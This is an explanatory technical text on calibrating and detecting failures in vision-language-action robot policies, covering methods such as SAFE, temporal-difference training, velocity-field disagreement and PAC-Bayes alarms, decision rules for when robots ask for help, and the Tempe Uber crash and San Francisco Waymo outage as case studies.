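Some policies, such as OpenVLA, choose each part of a movement from a fixed list of values, called tokens, and give every token a probability. These probabilities are for the next action, but an engineer wants the probability that the whole task will succeed. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested how well the token probabilities predict task success. They averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the first movement and compared this average with the outcome of the run. They tested four policies, with 500 simulated runs per group of tasks.

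For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the expected calibration error was generally lower on the groups of tasks with fewer failures. UniVLA and NORA, whose tokens represent compressed or latent actions, showed no such clear trend. The estimates are rough because each of the 12 bins held only about 42 runs, which gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points per bin at a success rate of 80%. All of these runs were on standard LIBERO, so they don't measure calibration under shift.

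OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through the task and then got worse. Early on, the policy has few observations of the scene. Towards the end, it may give a high probability to its next movement even though an earlier mistake has made success impossible.

Zollo and Zemel propose two corrections. One averages the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, which reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. For MolmoAct, the Brier score and one of the two versions of the calibration error got slightly worse. The other correction rescales the probability p_d of each of the seven dimensions of movement separately:

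corrected confidence = average over d of σ(α_d p_d + β_d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Engineers fit α_d and β_d to runs with known outcomes. Separate values for each action dimension make sense because nearly every demonstration contains gripper commands, while large wrist rotations may be rare.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why action probabilities alone can't be enough to detect failures. Suppose demonstrators open and close the empty gripper at random while moving the arm towards an object. A policy that imitates them correctly gives each gripper command a probability of 50%, even if it always completes the task.

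In four of the five combinations of policy and robot tested, the raw average action probability predicted success less accurately than a constant prediction of 50%. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, its Brier score was about 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the constant prediction (lower is better).

### Learning to predict success from recorded runs

If engineers have recorded both successes and failures, they can train a separate network to predict the outcome. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) trains one small network on a VLA policy's internal features across several tasks, and the network outputs a failure score at every step. SAFE raises an alarm when the score exceeds a conformal threshold calculated from successful runs. This adds little computation because the policy already produces the features, but the robot has to fail many times to supply the training data.

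The usual training method compares the prediction at every step with the final outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead use temporal differences, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. With f_t for the predicted probability of success at step t, and y for the outcome (1 or 0), the loss for one run of T steps is

Σ (f_t − f_{t+1})² + (f_T − y)², with the sum over steps 1 to T − 1

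Training moves each prediction towards the next one, and only the last prediction directly towards the outcome. During an update, a temporarily frozen copy of the network supplies the next prediction, f_{t+1}, which keeps training stable. The predictor with the lowest Brier score at each step is provably the expected outcome given everything seen so far, which reinforcement learning calls the value function.

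Suppose a parcel bumps against the side of the bin in only one recorded run. The gripper then reaches its usual lifting position and the run succeeds. Of the 100 recorded runs that reach that position, 60 succeed. Ordinary training moves the predicted chance of success after a bump towards 100%, because the only run with a bump succeeded. Temporal-difference training moves it towards 60%, because it uses the evidence from all 100 runs.

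The next table compares one version of SAFE with the same network trained by temporal differences, on tasks not used to train the detector. WidowX and Franka are physical robot arms.

| Policy and test | Brier score, SAFE | Brier score, temporal differences | AUROC, SAFE | AUROC, temporal differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
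| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Temporal differences improved the Brier score in five of the six tests. On the Franka arm, where exactly half of the recorded runs had failed, always predicting a 50% chance of failure would score 0.25, which is better than SAFE's 0.288.

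These detectors are also learned models, and they can perform worse on tasks outside their training data. For π0, SAFE's AUROC was 0.80 on tasks it was trained on and 0.65 on other tasks.

Action probabilities became useful once a network learned how they relate to outcomes. For OpenVLA on new LIBERO tasks, a network that used only these probabilities and temporal differences had a Brier score of 0.197, better than both results in the table that used internal features.

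### Why a good ranking is not calibration

In the table, the Brier score improved for OpenVLA and UniVLA on LIBERO while the AUROC got worse. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

A detector can rank runs perfectly and still be overconfident. Suppose it gives a 95% chance of success to every run that succeeds and a 90% chance to every run that fails. Its AUROC is 1, the maximum, but if half the runs fail, its average prediction is 92.5% while the success rate is 50%. Conversely, the grasp predictor that always outputs the base rate is calibrated but can't rank grasps.

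A robot could still use the first detector by raising an alarm below 92%. But an engineer needs labelled runs to find that threshold, and a shift in conditions can make it wrong. If a new camera lowers every score by 4 points, the runs keep the same order and the AUROC is still 1, but the detector raises an alarm on every run.

Lee and Har observed a milder version of this with a score that measures how far the policy's features are from those of earlier successful runs. On one group of tasks with changed surroundings, the score's AUROC was 0.948. But with a threshold set on unshifted runs, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it flags and the share of successes it does not flag) was only 0.682. It either missed more than 60% of the failures or raised false alarms on more than 60% of the successes.

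### Scores that need no failed runs

Failures on a physical robot can be dangerous and expensive, so several detection methods don't require examples of them. FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) fits a probability density to the features of observations from successful runs and raises an alarm when a new observation has a low density. But an unusual observation may be harmless. If someone leaves a piece of fruit on the table, the density may fall even though the policy can still do the task.

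Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure disagreement between policies instead. They fine-tune one pretrained policy twice on the same data in different random orders. For two flow-matching policies with velocity fields u₁ and u₂, they prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of actions is

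∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) × average of ‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

Here s goes from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action), and the average is over the points the first policy passes through. In practice, they add up the squared differences at the ten steps in which the policy generates an action, and call the result velocity-field disagreement (VFD).

The formula measures disagreement relative to how much the actions usually vary. If both policies generate normally distributed positions with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and their averages are 3 cm apart, the divergence is 3²/2 = 4.5. If the standard deviation is 3 cm, the same gap gives only 0.5. The divergence is correctly zero when both policies pass the mug on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but it is also zero if both have memorised the same old position of the bowl.

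Across two simulated benchmarks, one of them LIBERO-Plus, and a physical arm, VFD had an average balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for FAIL-Detect's score. VFD raised no false alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for FAIL-Detect's score. If these averages cover the same runs, VFD detected about 63% of failures and FAIL-Detect's score detected about 70%, so VFD's advantage was fewer false alarms. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 runs fail, VFD would raise about 63 correct alarms and 171 false ones.

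Lee and Har avoid training a second policy by adding random changes to the weights of the one they have. For a weight matrix with d inputs, the change is

ΔW = (σ/√d) A Bᵀ

A and B contain random numbers and have only 64 columns each, and σ sets the size of the change. For a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, this takes about 262,000 random numbers instead of 4.2 million. The method keeps four such variants fixed during a run, gives them and the original policy the same starting noise, and measures the variance of the five resulting actions. The idea is that policies with similar weights should choose similar actions wherever the training data determine the action. Since the changes are random, the variants aren't samples from the Bayesian posterior.

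The table gives average AUROCs for π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, with four groups of tasks in each row.

| What changed | Success rate | Spread of sampled actions | Entropy of sampled positions | Random weight changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object positions | 27% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Surroundings | 60% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 86% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

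The score based on random weight changes detected failures best on average, but only slightly better than the entropy of sampled positions (0.866 against 0.843). According to the theory, that entropy measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. All three scores detected failures least well when objects had been moved, the shift that caused the most failures.

Some of these AUROCs may be too high because failed runs last longer. A successful LIBERO run ends when the task is complete, while a failed one continues to the time limit. Lee and Har use the highest score in each run, which tends to be higher when the run has more scores. If the scores were pure noise, with 25 in each successful run and 50 in each failed one, the failed run in a pair would have the higher maximum two times in three, giving an AUROC of 0.67. Lee and Har don't describe a correction for this, while Francis-Meretzki and colleagues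 compare runs of a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

Lee and Har also trained π0.5 to pick up a green cup with a physical arm and tested it on a black one, in 30 successful and 20 failed runs. Randomly changing the model's weights detected failures with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.948 for a detector of unfamiliar features. They used weight changes of size σ = 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the arm, where σ = 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than chance. They needed ten failed runs to choose σ, so the method works without examples of failure only after tuning.

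Keller and colleagues' kernel variance takes the least computation, because it compares a new observation's features with those from the demonstrations. One version uses features from the vision-language backbone, and another uses those from the part that generates actions. The next table shows how well each score distinguished changed starting scenes from unchanged ones.

| Change to the starting scene | Kernel variance, backbone | Kernel variance, action generator | VFD |
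| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Camera moved by 4 cm and turned by 6° | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Noise added to the images | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The backbone version missed the wrong gripper position completely. A separate kernel on the robot's reported state detected it every time, so the information was in the input but not in the way the backbone version combined its features. (A change in the motors alone would leave all of these scores unchanged at the first step.)

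Detecting a change is different from predicting a failure. The action-generator version detected some changes almost perfectly, but their effects ranged from a drop in success rate of less than 20 percentage points to complete failure. Some scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

The last table summarises what each score requires. The accuracy figures come from different tests and can't be compared with each other.

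| Score | Input | Preparation | Extra computation in use | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | Internal features | Labelled successes and failures | One small network | AUROC 0.57–0.86 on new tasks |
| FAIL-Detect | Observation features | Successful runs only | One density model | Balanced accuracy 0.64 |
| VFD | Velocity fields of two policies | A second fine-tuned policy | 89 ms per action chunk, or 53% more time | Balanced accuracy 0.72 |
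| Random weight changes | Actions of five variants | Tuning of σ | Four more runs of the policy | AUROC 0.87 |
| Kernel variance | Internal features | One pass over the demonstrations | 0.8 minutes per 500 scenes, against 38.8 for VFD | AUROC 0.76–0.79 for failures under deliberate changes |

### What the usual LIBERO-10 test measures

Römer and colleagues also compared each score with the success rates of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. They trained a policy on three of these tasks and 30 others, then added demonstrations in rounds. They use "calibration" to mean the rank correlation between a task's average uncertainty and its success rate. But this correlation stays the same if every score doubles, so it measures only how well the scores rank the tasks by success rate.

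In October 2026, Keller and colleagues repeated this test and added a trivial baseline, the number of demonstrations the policy had received for each task. This count had a rank correlation of 0.82 with success, compared with 0.75 for VFD and 0.77 for the backbone kernel. Before the added rounds, the count's correlation was 0.94, because the policy almost always failed on the seven tasks without demonstrations and succeeded 70–88% of the time on the other three.

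A score can therefore have a high AUROC without distinguishing between runs of the same task. Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of runs on three tasks and never on the other seven, with 50 runs per task. A score that assigns the same high uncertainty to every run of the seven tasks and the same low uncertainty to every run of the three has an AUROC of 0.96 over all 500 runs, but only 0.5 within each of the three tasks.

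After ten rounds, VFD, a similar ensemble score and the two kernel scores had within-task AUROCs for failures between 0.54 and 0.61. These values are low partly because about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting scene, which no score based on that scene can predict. When Keller and colleagues deliberately changed the scenes and instructions, the within-task AUROC rose to 0.75 for VFD and 0.79 for the better kernel score. They recommend that researchers include the demonstration count as a reference, repeat each run, and report within-task results separately.

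Knowing which tasks a policy was not trained on is still useful, because nobody has a demonstration count for a new task in a new building. But a robot that repeats one familiar task needs to predict which attempts will fail, and the usual LIBERO-10 test provides little evidence of whether it can.

### Whether broader training data will solve the problem

Detecting failures would matter less if training on broader data made policies fail less often under shift, and success under shift has improved quickly. In the LIBERO-Plus tests of 2025, no policy succeeded more than 50.3% of the time from a changed starting pose. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported 96.2% for its own policy under this type of shift and 89.7% for the best competitor. Over all the LIBERO-Plus changes, its policy succeeded 87.8% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 85.7% of the time. The seven results for the older π0 average 56%.

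These gains would reduce overconfidence even if confidence never changed. A policy that is always 95% confident is overconfident by 39 percentage points if it succeeds 56% of the time, but by only 9 points if it succeeds 86% of the time.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from more data. The policy in *ΔWAM* lacked the large-scale robot pretraining that several of its competitors had, yet it did better than π0.5. Fei and colleagues credit diverse training data for the robustness of π0 and π0-FAST, but when the starting pose changed, π0 had the second-lowest success rate of their ten policies. The type of shift also matters. In Lee and Har's tests, π0.5 succeeded in 98% of runs in one group of tasks where objects looked different, but in only 11% in the hardest group where objects had moved.

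None of these papers measures how calibration changes as the training data grow. The closest evidence comes from Zollo and Zemel, who compared groups of tasks rather than amounts of training data. They found that OpenVLA and MolmoAct were better calibrated on the tasks where they succeeded more often, but the pattern was not clear for the other two policies. Römer and colleagues found that VFD's correlation with success was 0.71 for a policy with 550 million parameters, 0.53 for one with 900 million and 0.44 for one with 6 billion. The three policies also differ in design and pretraining, so size may not be the cause.

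Keller and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores remained useful as they added demonstrations. They handed the most uncertain starting scenes to a stronger policy and measured the gain on a scale where choosing scenes at random scores 0 and choosing them with perfect hindsight scores 1. At first, SmolVLA succeeded 24% of the time, and choosing scenes by VFD or the kernel scores achieved 0.63 to 0.65. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, SmolVLA's success rate rose to about 50%, but the result for VFD fell to 0.31 and those for the kernel scores fell to 0.38 and 0.39.

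The added demonstrations removed the failures that were easiest to predict, those on tasks the policy had never trained on. A larger share of the remaining failures came from tasks it had trained on, where all the scores predicted failure poorly. Broader data could therefore make failures both rarer and harder to predict. This result comes from one small policy and at most 50 added demonstrations, so it may not hold for policies trained on far more data.

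## What a robot does with an uncertainty estimate

A failure score affects what a robot does only when the robot's software uses it to choose between acting, asking a person for help and switching to more cautious behaviour. The harm from an inaccurate score therefore depends on both that choice and the size of the error.

### When to ask for help

Let p be the probability that the robot's next action fails, C the cost of a failure and c the cost of asking. If the robot acts, its expected loss is p × C. If it asks, and the person always gives the right answer, it loses c. It should therefore ask when

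p × C > c, which is the same as p > c/C

With C = 100 and c = 5, the robot should ask whenever its chance of failure is above 5%.

Suppose a robot predicts a 98% chance of success for a grasp that succeeds 80% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2 from acting, which is less than the 5 it would lose by not acting, so it acts. The true expected loss from acting is 0.20 × 100 = 20.

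Overconfidence harms a robot's decision only when its estimate and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold for acting. A robot that outputs 99% when the true probability is 96% is still right to act, and one that outputs 90% when the true probability is 50% is still right to ask for help. Expected calibration error does not depend on the threshold, so two robots with the same calibration error can make decisions of very different quality.

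The person the robot asks may also be wrong. If the action fails with probability p without help and still fails with probability r after help, the robot should ask when (p − r) × C > c, where C is the loss from a failure and c is the loss from asking. If r = 2% and c is 5% of C, the robot should ask only when its confidence is below 93%.

### The cost of asking too often

A robot that estimates a 90% chance of success when the true chance is 99% is underconfident. It asks for help at a loss of 5, when acting would lose only 1 on average. The loss is smaller than in the overconfident case, but needless requests can be far more common. The table covers a hypothetical 1,000 grasps, of which 950 have a 99% chance of success and 50 have an 80% chance.

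| Robot | Requests for help | Expected cost of failures | Cost of asking | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate confidence | 50 | 950 | 250 | 1,200 |
| Never asks | 0 | 1,950 | 0 | 1,950 |
| Always asks | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Here, always asking is worse than never asking. The order reverses once a failure costs more than about 256.

A fixed penalty for asking is also a simplification, because operators have limited time. In their 2026 research agenda, Sinha and colleagues warn that robots that hand over control too readily can overwhelm their operators and cause delays. In a standard queueing model, where one operator needs a minute per request on average and both the arrivals and the handling times are random, a robot waits an average of 1/(60 − requests per hour) hours for its answer. That is 2 minutes at 30 requests per hour, 10 minutes at 54 and a full hour at 59.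 At 60 or more, the queue grows without limit. A slightly more cautious threshold that is harmless for one robot can therefore overwhelm the operator of a fleet.

Sinha and colleagues add that uncertainty alone is unlikely to identify every dangerous situation. In one of their examples, a robot switches off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance. The robot could be correctly certain that it will succeed in switching off the power, so a rule that makes it request help when failure is likely would not stop it.

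### Falling back when the scene is new

A robot can do without an operator if it has a cautious behaviour of its own. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, built such a system for a robot that navigates by camera. One neural network predicts from the images which movements are safe. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct the training images. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the robot treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of novelty, ignores the first network and reverts to a safe baseline policy.

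In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than the baseline policy alone. A course that takes the baseline 90 seconds would take the robot 60. An unnecessary fallback to the baseline on that course would add at most 30 seconds and take none of an operator's time, so engineers can accept many false alarms.

*Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter's doctoral thesis, also describes a version that needs no separate novelty detector. It estimates the probability of a collision with a Bayesian method that relies on data in familiar situations and on a cautious prior elsewhere. In an example with invented figures, the prior is a 50% chance of collision and counts as much as five recorded runs. If 500 similar runs include five collisions, the estimate is (2.5 + 5)/505, or 1.5%, and the robot drives fast. If there are no similar runs, the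 estimate stays at 50% and the robot slows down. In the thesis, this approach allowed collision-free navigation at up to twice the speed of conventional planners.

The fallback also lets the robot collect data in a new place with less risk. Richter reports that the camera-based system can start with no training. It treats everything as novel at first, labels its own experience, and gradually learns to drive quickly through more environments.

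All of this depends on the baseline policy being safe in the new place. For a slow ground robot, a conventional planner that stays within the mapped area is a good candidate if the range sensors still work. An arm holding a hot pan, or a car in the middle of a junction, may have no equally simple option.

### Whether the novelty matters

A new carpet is novel but usually harmless. McAllister and colleagues designed a method to ignore such changes by translating unfamiliar images into familiar ones. They compared it with a score that measures only novelty, using recorded drives of a remote-controlled car. The training data came from one building, and the 29,138 test movements came from another with different corridors, floors and walls.

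Each method except the pure novelty score predicts the time to a collision. For the methods that also estimate their own uncertainty, the car asks for help if

predicted time − β × standard deviation < 2 seconds

A larger β makes the car request help more often. McAllister and colleagues assumed that help always prevents the crash and calculated the share of crashes each method would prevent at different levels of autonomy.

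| Method | Crashes averted, car autonomous 50% of the time | 70% of the time | 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty score alone | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Single network | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| Single network and novelty score | 81.3% | 62.0% | 7.6% |
| Single network on translated images | 87.5% | 76.1% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble on translated images | 91.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

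A car that asked at random half of the time would avert about half of the crashes. Using the novelty score to decide when to ask averted less than a quarter, which is worse than chance. Adding the score to the single network's predictions also made them less useful. One reason is that the scores for the two buildings overlapped considerably, so they didn't reliably separate new images from old ones.

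This is consistent with Richter and Roy's result, because their novelty check triggers a fallback with little downside, while this test assumes that each alarm uses up some of a limited amount of help. But the test shows that unfamiliarity can be a poor predictor of failure.

Using an ensemble helped more than translating the images. At 90% autonomy, the ensemble raised the share of averted crashes by 14.5 percentage points over the single network, and adding translation lowered it by 1.2 points. Even the best method at that level missed more than a third of the crashes.

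The right amount of autonomy depends on how bad a crash is compared with needing help. Suppose a crash is about to happen in 2 of every 100 moments, and each moment of help counts as a loss of 5. If a crash counts as a loss of 100, the total loss per 100 moments for the ensemble with translated images is 122 at 90% autonomy and 267 at 50%. If a crash counts as 1,000, the total is 770 at 90% autonomy and 422 at 50%, so the car should get help far more often.

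### Turning a broken bound into an alarm

Both of these designs judge a situation from what the robot sees, while Farid and colleagues judge it from the results of the robot's actions. They start with a PAC-Bayes bound on a policy's average cost in its training conditions. If the robot's average cost in a new place is well above the bound, the conditions have probably changed in a way that affects the task.

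For n new environments, the alarm goes off if

average observed cost > bound + √(log(1/δ′) / (2n))

The square root allows for bad luck in a small sample. If the bound itself fails with probability at most δ, a false alarm has a probability of at most δ + δ′. Farid and colleagues trained an arm to grasp mugs, with a guaranteed failure rate of at most 10% and δ = 0.01. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, δ′ is 0.04, and the formula gives these thresholds:

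| Attempts in the new place | Failures needed for an alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 8 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 100 | 23 |

The detector therefore catches a drastic change quickly. When bowls replaced the mugs, it raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three on a physical arm. A moderate change takes longer to detect. If the failure rate rises to 30%, as in the warehouse example, the chance of an alarm reaches about one half only after 40 attempts, about 12 of which fail. At the costs given earlier, those attempts lose about 1,200, while asking every time would have cost 200.

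The method developed by Farid and colleagues rarely flags changes that do no harm. In simulation, they tested a drone on obstacle courses that were arranged differently from the training courses but were no harder. The new method classed 0.1% of the test batches as out-of-distribution, while two standard detectors based on the network's outputs classed 100% and 98.6% that way.

The method can also detect changes that cameras don't show. In a test on a physical drone, a fan produced wind of up to about 5 metres per second. The wind didn't appear in the depth images that the policy received, but it affected the flights, and at full strength it triggered the alarm. For the same reason, the method could in principle detect a worn gripper. However, when Farid and colleagues narrowed the gaps between the obstacles, ten flights weren't enough to trigger the alarm.

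A similar test checks whether the new place is no worse than the training conditions. Engineers can limit the probability of a false pass, but the test is hard to pass because the robot has to perform clearly better than it did in training. For a policy that fails less than 10% of the time, passing takes more than 160 attempts without a failure, at the same 5% error limit. When neither test passes, the detector outputs "unknown". Both error limits can hold even if most outputs are "unknown", and the robot still has to decide what to do in those cases.

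The guarantee applies to a batch of independent attempts whose size the engineer chooses in advance. A robot that repeats the test after every attempt has more chances of a false alarm. Farid and colleagues leave repeated testing to future work, along with a version that uses predicted performance so that the robot doesn't have to fail first. Those predictions would have to come from another model, which could also be wrong in the new place.

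### A slower system that checks the fast one

The remedy Roy and colleagues suggest also needs a second model. They borrow from dual-process theory, which divides human thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. In a robot, a trained network would be the fast system, because it maps an image to an action in a fixed time. The slow system would be a planner, a symbolic reasoner or a physical simulation. They note that in people the slow system can suppress, inform and train the fast one.

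Engineers could train a model to predict whether the rest of the system will succeed on a given input, much as the failure detectors for vision-language-action (VLA) policies do. They could also run a simplified causal model of the world alongside the network and use the probability it assigns to the network's answer as a measure of confidence. For a grasp predictor, the causal model might simulate the lift and compare the result with the predicted one.

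This solves the problem only if the second system doesn't fail in the same situations as the first. Suppose the fast system fails on 20% of warehouse grasps. If the checker misses one failure in ten at random, 2% of all grasps fail without a warning. If half of the failures involve film that neither system has encountered, and the checker misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, the figure rises to 11%. A laboratory test without film wouldn't reveal the difference.

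A checker trained on the same data as the fast system is the most likely to fail in the same cases. A physical simulation is less likely to, but it can still contain the same assumption in another form. If its friction value comes from cardboard, it will predict that the gripper can hold film. Roy and colleagues also propose training the fast network to imitate the slow system's answers. This saves computation, but the network also learns the slow system's mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

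Running the slow system only on demand creates a further problem. If the fast system's own confidence determines when the slow one is called, an overconfident network never calls it in the cases that matter most. Running both systems all the time avoids this but takes more computation. Roy and colleagues list the choice between the two arrangements as an open question.

The most promising checkers are probably those that use different information from the model they check, such as the motor current, the weight on the wrist or the outcome of the last attempt. Sinha and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on out-of-distribution data, ask whether a monitor with access to all of a robot's sensors could predict poor performance before a failure occurs. Using different information makes the checker less likely to repeat the model's errors, but it can still be wrong in a situation that nobody anticipated.

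### The 2018 collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

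The Uber car's sensors detected the pedestrian nearly six seconds before the impact. According to the investigators' findings, quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict her path as the classification changed.

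About 1.2 seconds before the impact, Uber's software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* describes this as too late to brake safely and avoid the pedestrian. The software then suppressed extreme braking and steering to prevent erratic driving, according to The Standard's *Software behind self-driving Uber crash didn't recognize jaywalkers*. The car's built-in Volvo collision-avoidance systems were not active, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene, and she braked only after the impact.

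KQED gives the car's speed as 43 miles per hour. At that speed, it was about 115 metres from the point of impact six seconds before the collision, and 23 metres from it 1.2 seconds before. The NTSB describes the road as dry. If hard braking slows a car by 7 metres per second every second, stopping takes about 26 metres. A car that braked fully 1.2 seconds before the collision would therefore still have hit her, but at roughly 15 miles per hour.

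The case is strong evidence that a system can fail when its designers leave out a possibility, as in the gripper example, where neither hypothesis was true. If the software has no option for a pedestrian crossing there, more accurate probabilities for the other options don't help. The changing labels were also a usable warning. A rule that slowed the car whenever an object near its path kept changing class might have given it time to stop, even without any probability estimate.

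The case is much weaker evidence that the classifier was overconfident in the sense of stating probabilities that were too high, because these accounts don't give its probabilities. It may have assigned 99% to each wrong label in turn, or it may have assigned 40% and the planner didn't account for the uncertainty. Better calibration would not have changed the limit on braking, the inactive Volvo systems or the reliance on an inattentive operator, which were decisions about what to do with a warning.

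### The 2025 power outage in San Francisco

During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars reportedly requested confirmation at about the same time. This is nearly the opposite of what happened in Tempe, because cars that request confirmation have at least detected uncertainty.

Staffing plans often assume that requests arrive independently. In an invented fleet of 200 cars, each car asks for help once every four hours, and ten operators each need one minute per request. On an average day, the operators are busy about 8% of the time. If a single event makes all 200 cars ask at once, the last car waits 20 minutes for its request to be completed. Assuming independence here is the same error as with the laser readings, which were all affected by one misplaced wall.

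The wait also affects whether a car should ask for help or act. If a car blocks a junction while it waits, and this raises the penalty for asking from 5 to 25, the threshold from the start of this section falls from 95% to 75% confidence. A car that is 90% confident should then act, but it can do so only if its software accounts for the length of the queue. An alternative is to give the cars a cautious rule for such events in advance, so that they don't need an answer.

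The reported requests don't show whether the cars were too cautious. To find out, engineers would have to check whether each car would have acted correctly without an answer. If the planned actions were right 99% of the time, the cars were underconfident, but if they were right only 80% of the time, asking was justified and there were too few operators. The requests also provide no evidence about overconfidence, which would appear in the cases where cars drove on without asking.
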